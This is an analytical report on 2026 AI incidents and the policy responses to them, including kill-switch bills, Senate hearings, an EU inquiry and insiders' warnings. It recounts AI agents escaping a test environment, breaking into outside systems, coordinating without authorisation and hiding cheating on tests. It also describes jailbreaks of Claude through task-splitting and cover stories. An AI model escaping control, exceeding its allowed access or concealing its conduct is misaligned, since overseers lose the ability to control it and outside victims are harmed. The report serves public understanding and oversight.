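Without an agreement, a review of American models can delay the spread of a hacking ability only until a Chinese open model has it too. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, as Mozilla did. The less controversial half of Trump's order, on patching and protecting computer systems, may therefore be the more important half, because once a flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it, whichever country's model they use.

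## The AI agents' break-ins disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, which nobody had asked them to attack. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Claude Mythos, by contrast, alarmed officials because of what an attacker might do with it.

### What the companies disclosed, and when

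On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had entered the systems of three unnamed organisations. Both companies were testing their models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards lowered, and the models attacked real systems while trying to complete the tests.

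The known damage was modest. OpenAI's agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, along with passwords and similar credentials. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both took much longer to notice the break-ins than to announce them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how serious the problem was. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face around July 10. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and on July 16 it announced that it suspected an AI agent, without knowing whose. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20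 and announced this publicly on July 21.

Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April. It found them only because OpenAI's announcement led it to start reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day it had identified all three cases, and on July 27 it told the victims. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

Almost everything the public learned therefore came from the companies responsible. After Chernobyl, a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted to an accident. Similarly, an outsider, Hugging Face, detected the break-in in OpenAI's case, but no outsider did in Anthropic's. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might never have searched its records.

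*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, soon asked the company to share "far more details". In a letter his office published on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that new evidence pointed to a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than OpenAI had first disclosed (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Any count of such incidents depends on how often agents misbehave, how hard companies look, and how much they choose to report.

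### What people thought it meant

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wanted people to "take this as a warning shot to not make them smarter". He thought this would probably require global collaboration, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, 2026).

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is good evidence for this reading. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 joined a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They then spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Some agents reasoned that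 the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to join.

In August OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", but it drew a different lesson than Soares did. It promised to improve its safeguards and to slow progress only when they could not keep up.

The Associated Press reported that others thought the result should not be very surprising, because OpenAI had chosen to turn off some safeguards. Anthropic said something similar about its own incidents, which it considered "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make a model's goals match what its developers intend. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. OpenAI's later tests also support this reading, since its models could be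 over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

But OpenAI's models had no open connection and got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. One of Anthropic's older models kept attacking in all four of its test runs after it recognised that the target was real. Companies have to lower safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, so the same conditions will come up again. If the result was predictable, it is harder to excuse OpenAI for monitoring these tests less closely than much of its other work.

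John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that the abilities that let models attack computer systems also help people defend them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender". His company had used openly available models to investigate the attack, which supports his view, though the company also has an interest in promoting such models. But access to better AI will not help an organisation that hasn't fixed its passwords. Anthropic's models broke into organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the organisations didn't notice.

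Thickstun also offered the most cynical reading. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he said investors hear its stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether Anthropic's disclosure reflected real worry or was marketing. OpenAI used its announcement to invite security teams to apply for access to its models. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and the disclosure exposed OpenAI to investigations and a lawsuit. Even if OpenAI may have benefited from the story, Hugging Face confirmed the break-in, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour.

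Soares's reading fits OpenAI's incident better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's agents broke out and tried to conceal it. Anthropic's incidents look more like badly run tests, apart from the model that carried on after recognising a real target. OpenAI also found that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help the whole group, whereas Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Neither case settles whether the right response is to stop building smarter models.

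### A kill switch bill within two days

By early December, the break-ins had led to no new federal law and no fine. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the earliest proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. They would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

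The sponsors had probably started drafting before July 21. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), also cites the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law to take Anthropic's models offline in June. Lieu argued in an opinion article that officials had to improvise then, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

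The bill fits the June episode better than the break-ins. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and it began doing so on July 19, once it knew what was happening. But it had not recognized early on that something was wrong. The duty to report incidents would therefore have been more relevant than the kill switch, though a report after the fact would not have stopped the first attack either.

The bill also would not affect models that anyone can download, Rep. Ted Lieu's office confirmed in August. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, which matters to anyone who thinks it treated Anthropic unfairly in June. Lieu's announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. But Congress had no consensus on federal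 AI rules when he introduced the bill, as Roll Call noted in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, and it hasn't done so.

### Letters, a subpoena and a pause

On July 27 Hugging Face, the victim, asked OpenAI for $100 million and for its records of what the agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that nothing forced OpenAI to agree.

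On August 3, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). A week later, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 51 signatures, but these came from only 29 members, because all 22 who signed the letter to Anthropic also signed the one to OpenAI.

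In their letter to OpenAI, which Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published, the signers asked 23 questions, including how often in the past year an agent inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. They also asked for the logs of the incident by August 24. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, but neither released its logs. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026), Casar called the replies "insufficient" and set a new deadline of September 15. The signers belonged to the minority party in the House, so they could not compel an answer.

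Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, did have that power. On August 24 he opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a demand for information that courts can enforce, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* reported. This was more forceful than anything Congress had done, although a subpoena only requires a company to provide information, not to test its models in a particular way.

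OpenAI imposed the clearest restraint on AI development. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. It also began to require closer monitoring of tests like the one that had gone wrong. These changes may have done more to prevent another break-in than all the letters, but they were voluntary, and OpenAI could decide when to resume. By September 9, Blumenthal had written to complain that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was reportedly harder to audit.

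### The lawsuit and the Senate hearing

On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In a letter obtained by Axios, he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, alleging that the company broke the state's computer-access law. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. The order would largely repeat what LASST says the law already requires, but a court could punish OpenAI for violating the order. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

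The next day Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hawley suggested making developers liable for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing laws might already apply but wanted clearer ones. He urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if nobody proved it was at fault.

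The senators were less willing to slow AI down. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose. His point is reasonable about agents that escape, but it doesn't address the worry that China would keep training stronger models under tight control.

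### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Union could respond without passing a new law. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, and it sent the companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, revealed this on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

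By November 25, the Commission had sent each company two requests and received answers to all of them, according to the Taiwanese report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The second request asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission's spokesman would not publish the number of incidents.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

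The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act clearly doesn't apply to such activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that it can apply once a model escapes a test and affects the European market, and noted that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission might also treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks properly. The official's argument is easier to make against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because Anthropic's victims haven't been named and the public can't tell whether any of them does business in Europe.

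### Scoring the break-ins as a warning shot

The eight criteria for a warning shot are meant to identify events that could bring about a halt to more capable AI. By that standard, the break-ins score as follows:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened, at two companies. |
| Timely | Met | The harm was limited, and governments still had time to act. |
| Visceral | Partly | Agents plotting together make a vivid story, but nobody was hurt. |
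| Sudden | Partly | OpenAI's news came in one day, but further disclosures followed over several weeks. |
| Unexpected | Partly | OpenAI called it unprecedented, but researchers had warned of such behaviour for years. |
| Attributed to AI | Met | Both developers said that their own models had done it. |
| Producing backlash | Partly | Politicians in both parties criticised the companies, but few wanted to stop AI development. |
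| Met by an available response | Partly | A shutdown bill and the EU's rules were at hand, but no comparable plan for a halt was close to adoption. |

Informed readers would disagree most about the surprise criterion. Anyone who thinks the lowered safeguards explain the result would mark it as not met, while a legislator who had never heard of a model leaving a test environment might mark it as fully met. The legislator's opinion may matter more, because legislators write the laws.

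The score for timing depends on forecasts of AI progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that companies could fully automate AI research within two years. Given how long most treaties take, someone who expects this could reasonably say the warning came late.

The attribution of the attacks to AI models looks secure, but people can accept it and still blame careless testing. That view leads to better test environments and more monitoring, which is roughly what both companies promised. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". The seventh criterion would score higher if his bill counts as backlash than if only opposition to AI development itself does.

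The scores shouldn't be added up, because the criteria are all supposed to be met at once and one serious failure can prevent a halt. The break-ins do much better for a more modest aim, such as making companies report incidents, because that doesn't need backlash and a bill was available within two days. Congress still hadn't passed the bill more than four months later, so even a well-timed proposal with sponsors in both parties needs support from the people who decide what comes to a vote.

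## Insiders' warnings and the US election, September to December 2026

On September 8, while the kill switch bill was pending in the House, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

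This trigger consisted only of statements, and insiders had made similar ones before. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

Coxon probably drew more attention because someone who resigns gives something up, and because reporters could focus on one person and one story. The break-ins had also made it easier to imagine AI escaping human control. In that respect the resignation resembled what Kingdon calls a symbol. Some sceptics treat such warnings as advertising for powerful products. Coxon denied that this was a "marketing stunt", and a researcher who has just quit has less reason to advertise the company than its chief executive.

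### Amodei's case for slowing down

Four days later that chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

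He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

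Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes researchers can learn much about those dangers from today's models, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

This addresses a weakness in the 2023 proposal, but Amodei concedes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China's, Chinese projects will pull ahead. If that lead is shorter than a year, the agreement among democracies can't provide the time he wants, and his plan depends on an agreement with China.

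### Support from rivals and a dare from Sacks

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

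The endorsements did not settle how much the companies should slow down. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That would explain why bitter rivals agreed so fast, though it doesn't show that they were insincere.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Sacks told a Politico conference on September 16 the "hoax" was the idea that humanity would soon go extinct.

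Sacks had taken the cyber risks from Mythos more seriously. Other companies could check the flaws that Mythos found in their software, but there is no similar way to check a forecast of extinction. Insiders may therefore persuade people like Sacks more easily by demonstrating a risk than by predicting one.

His dare was a reasonable test of sincerity but not quite a fair one, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei had also pointed out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Anthropic had already promised to let evaluators in, regardless of what anyone else did. But in late November it was still telling Axios that it might slow down or hold back development.

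### Eight days before the window closed

The effect on Congress was quick. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a Semafor report of September 10 that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. They were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and Thune is the majority leader, so this effort, unlike the kill switch bill, had support from people who decide what comes to a vote.

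The sources considered the bipartisan Senate bill the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterm elections on November 3. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it the following week. OpenAI was also lobbying for legislation, and on September 9 it urged congressional offices to "act now". Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks.

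The senators had no agreed text, and by September 11 they were disagreeing about how far to go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). On September 15, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a possible "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The next day, according to White, Semafor reported that the draft could require companies to get government approval before launching certain models. The negotiators were still choosing between these two very different powers in the week the House was due to leave.

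Solender reports that the House was about to begin a six-week recess lasting until after the election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before leaving. The negotiators would have had little more than a week to agree on a text, persuade the House to act and win support from both parties, since most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

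On September 16, eight days after Coxon's posts, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed the leadership for a vote on their existing bill to set up a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems. In their letter, they cited the agents' break-ins as proof of the danger. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting.

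*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that week that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Yet Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible, said that "nobody has put a product on the table except for Jay", meaning Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The Commons Library says a window can close because no single proposal emerges from the competing ones, which is roughly what happened.

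By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the next Congress in January.

The Senate could still act quickly when nobody objected, so the calendar was probably not the main obstacle there. At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, but two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

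President Trump was another obstacle that an extra month would not have removed. On September 14 he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX". If he had vetoed a bill, Congress would have needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override him.

California's example shows the value of having finished legislation ready. On September 9, the day after the resignation, Governor Newsom announced that he had signed two AI safety bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The legislature had passed both before Coxon wrote his warning, so it can't have led to their passage.

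### An accord to self-police

On September 29, Trump responded to the alarm by signing a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have independent auditors check them, and create board committees to review their reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Johnson attended the meeting but promised no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

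None of the steps the Associated Press describes would slow AI development, and the companies were already taking some of them or had promised to. An auditor checking a company's controls may also see much less than evaluators with an employee's access. The accord came 17 days after a call to slow down, and promised better auditing instead. The signers did write that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", which was more than Trump had offered two weeks earlier. They could agree quickly because the accord required so little of anyone, as was the case with the conventions after Chernobyl.

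### Three dismissals and the unreleased models

On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. These accounts come from the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

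The two sides partly describe the same conduct, since a researcher could share sensitive information with an evaluator believing it was part of his job. Outsiders can't judge whether he broke a rule without knowing what the rules allowed and what he shared. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the dismissals, even if justified, could make future warnings rarer. They also matter for Amodei's first step, because evaluators inside a company learn less if employees are unsure what they're allowed to share.

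On November 24, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

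OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is reasonable, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test. It also supports the earlier worry that government reviews focused on release would miss dangers from internal use.

"Many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and outsiders can't test a model they can't use. The report is therefore weaker evidence than the break-ins, which a victim confirmed. But it describes concern at two competing companies, and neither dismissed the worry in the responses Axios reported.

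### The caucus and three proposals

On November 19, House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that cannot pass legislation. Its 26 founding members make up only 6 per cent of the House. Seven are Republicans, and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, points out that this is notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. One of the three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

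The group cited the July break-ins in its announcement. It plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together after a security incident to brief lawmakers and help develop solutions. That could be useful preparation, since the senators in September were trying to settle basic questions while the alarm was under way.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they require:

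| Proposal | Main backer | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

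The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's essay, with evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of progress. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning would run out between March and September 2027.

### Leicht's forecast of a window after the midterms

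Anton Leicht had predicted some of this early in the year in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). He expected deadlock until the midterms, then a brief window for action soon after the new Congress took office in January 2027. He thought the window would close towards the end of that year, when presidential candidates would start campaigning and would rather fight over AI than settle it.

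The first part of the forecast was right, but partly for the wrong reason. Leicht expected Democrats to do the blocking because they could hope for better terms in the next Congress. But in September, Democrats asked the House to stay and work on AI, while Republican leaders and the president resisted. Leicht also expected concern to grow as people used AI more widely and saw it do harm, and did not predict a sudden alarm led by the industry's staff.

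These errors matter for the second part, which nobody can test before January. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a bill Congress agreed on, because a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of becoming president. Trump's "hoax" post makes him less likely to sign, although his signature on the accord shows that he will accept some safety measures if they cost companies little. Leicht also expected the bargaining to include a law that overrides state rules. None of the three proposals offers that, so they look more like opening positions than the compromise he expected.

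Some evidence supports him. The caucus and the three proposals suggest that fewer legislators are content to do nothing, which was Leicht's main condition for a window. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members already previewing how the next Congress will deal with AI. Leicht advised preparing good versions of the measures politicians already want, such as rules on child safety or jobs, because he feared that a Congress eager to do something would pass a weak law.

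### What the polls asked

By autumn, most Americans were worried about AI. In a poll published on October 8, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities in both parties said "too fast". In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Newsweek cites Quinnipiac findings that 74 per cent don't trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 per cent want the country to set safety guardrails.

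The wording makes some of these majorities look firmer than they are. The 73 per cent includes both people who are very concerned and people who are only somewhat concerned. Almost anyone can support "guardrails", because the word doesn't commit them to a particular rule or to giving anything up. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose a slowdown if it means China gets ahead, the objection senators and committee chairs raised most often. The polls show support for doing something about AI, but they don't show which of the three proposals the public would prefer.

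A single poll taken after an event also cannot show that the event changed anyone's mind, because pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after. Much of the support for regulation seems to have been there already. Leicht wrote early in the year that polls clearly showed voters wanted legislation, and the poll that Lieu cited for the kill switch bill in July showed strong support.

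The September warnings may have done more to change how politicians saw public opinion. Berkowitz describes legislators suddenly realising, 51 days before an election, that they could win support by cracking down on AI. In midterm polling that the caucus cited, more than half of voters considered AI a major issue, and 43 per cent trusted neither party to manage it.

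## Warnings that changed little

Jacob Coxon's resignation led senators to start negotiating a bill within two days. Three other AI events of 2025 and 2026 involved real attacks or a narrowly avoided confrontation, but drew much smaller responses, at least at first. Comparing them with the larger triggers can suggest why some warnings fail, but not how often, because these three stand out for how little followed them.

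### A spying campaign run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on November 13, attributes the activity to a group that the company believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of these organisations.

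People chose the targets and built the software that directed the attack. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it worked for a security company. Claude then searched for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also invented some passwords and presented public information as secret.

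Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities before the public heard about this. Congress responded fairly quickly, and on November 26 three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic and two other companies to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025).

Nobody brought a concrete legislative proposal to the December 17 hearing, LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican, suggested a bipartisan working group to develop proposals. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, wanted Congress to renew an expiring law that protects companies from liability when they report cyberattacks to the government.

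Logan Graham of Anthropic asked for rapid testing of models for abilities that affect national security, a way for developers to share threat information with the government, and better AI tools for defenders. Trump's June 2026 order includes something close to all three. The order followed Claude Mythos, which had alarmed officials far more than the spying campaign, so the campaign may have helped prepare a response without opening a window for action itself. By Birkland's two-year standard, the campaign can't be called a failed trigger until November 2027.

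### The theft of Mexican government data

In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security disclosed that hackers had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The hackers took 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died.

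Claude resisted at first. When the attacker told it to delete logs, it replied that legitimate security testers don't need to hide their actions, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The attacker then got past the safeguards by giving it a detailed set of instructions. Gambit later calculated that this had taken 40 minutes, and that Claude had generated and carried out about 75 per cent of the remote hacking.

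Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts. Mexico's national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. The national digital agency called cybersecurity a priority but would not discuss the attacks. Officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, though it is unclear whether these were the same breaches.

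Officials may have done more later or in private. But it is hard to build support for a new law on an event that some of the supposed victims say never happened. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it announced $61 million in funding at the same time. The two AI companies banned the accounts, which is better evidence that the misuse was real.

Mexico had suffered another large breach weeks earlier, when a group called Chronus published data from public institutions and political parties. A consultancy cited by El Cronista said scarce legislation and limited investment in technology had made the damage worse. A Mexican legislator could therefore argue for stronger cybersecurity without mentioning AI.

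### A false report about a Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, two days after the Senate's window for an AI safety law had all but closed, CNN revealed a near miss from the spring. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated during the war with Iran and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

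Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), citing CNN's sources, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public information and reached the wrong conclusion. The sources said the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official report, which made them look more reliable than they were.

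Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. One source said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

Within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations by inspectors general, the officials who look into wrongdoing and waste inside government agencies. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. They wanted the investigators to look for other failures unknown to the public.

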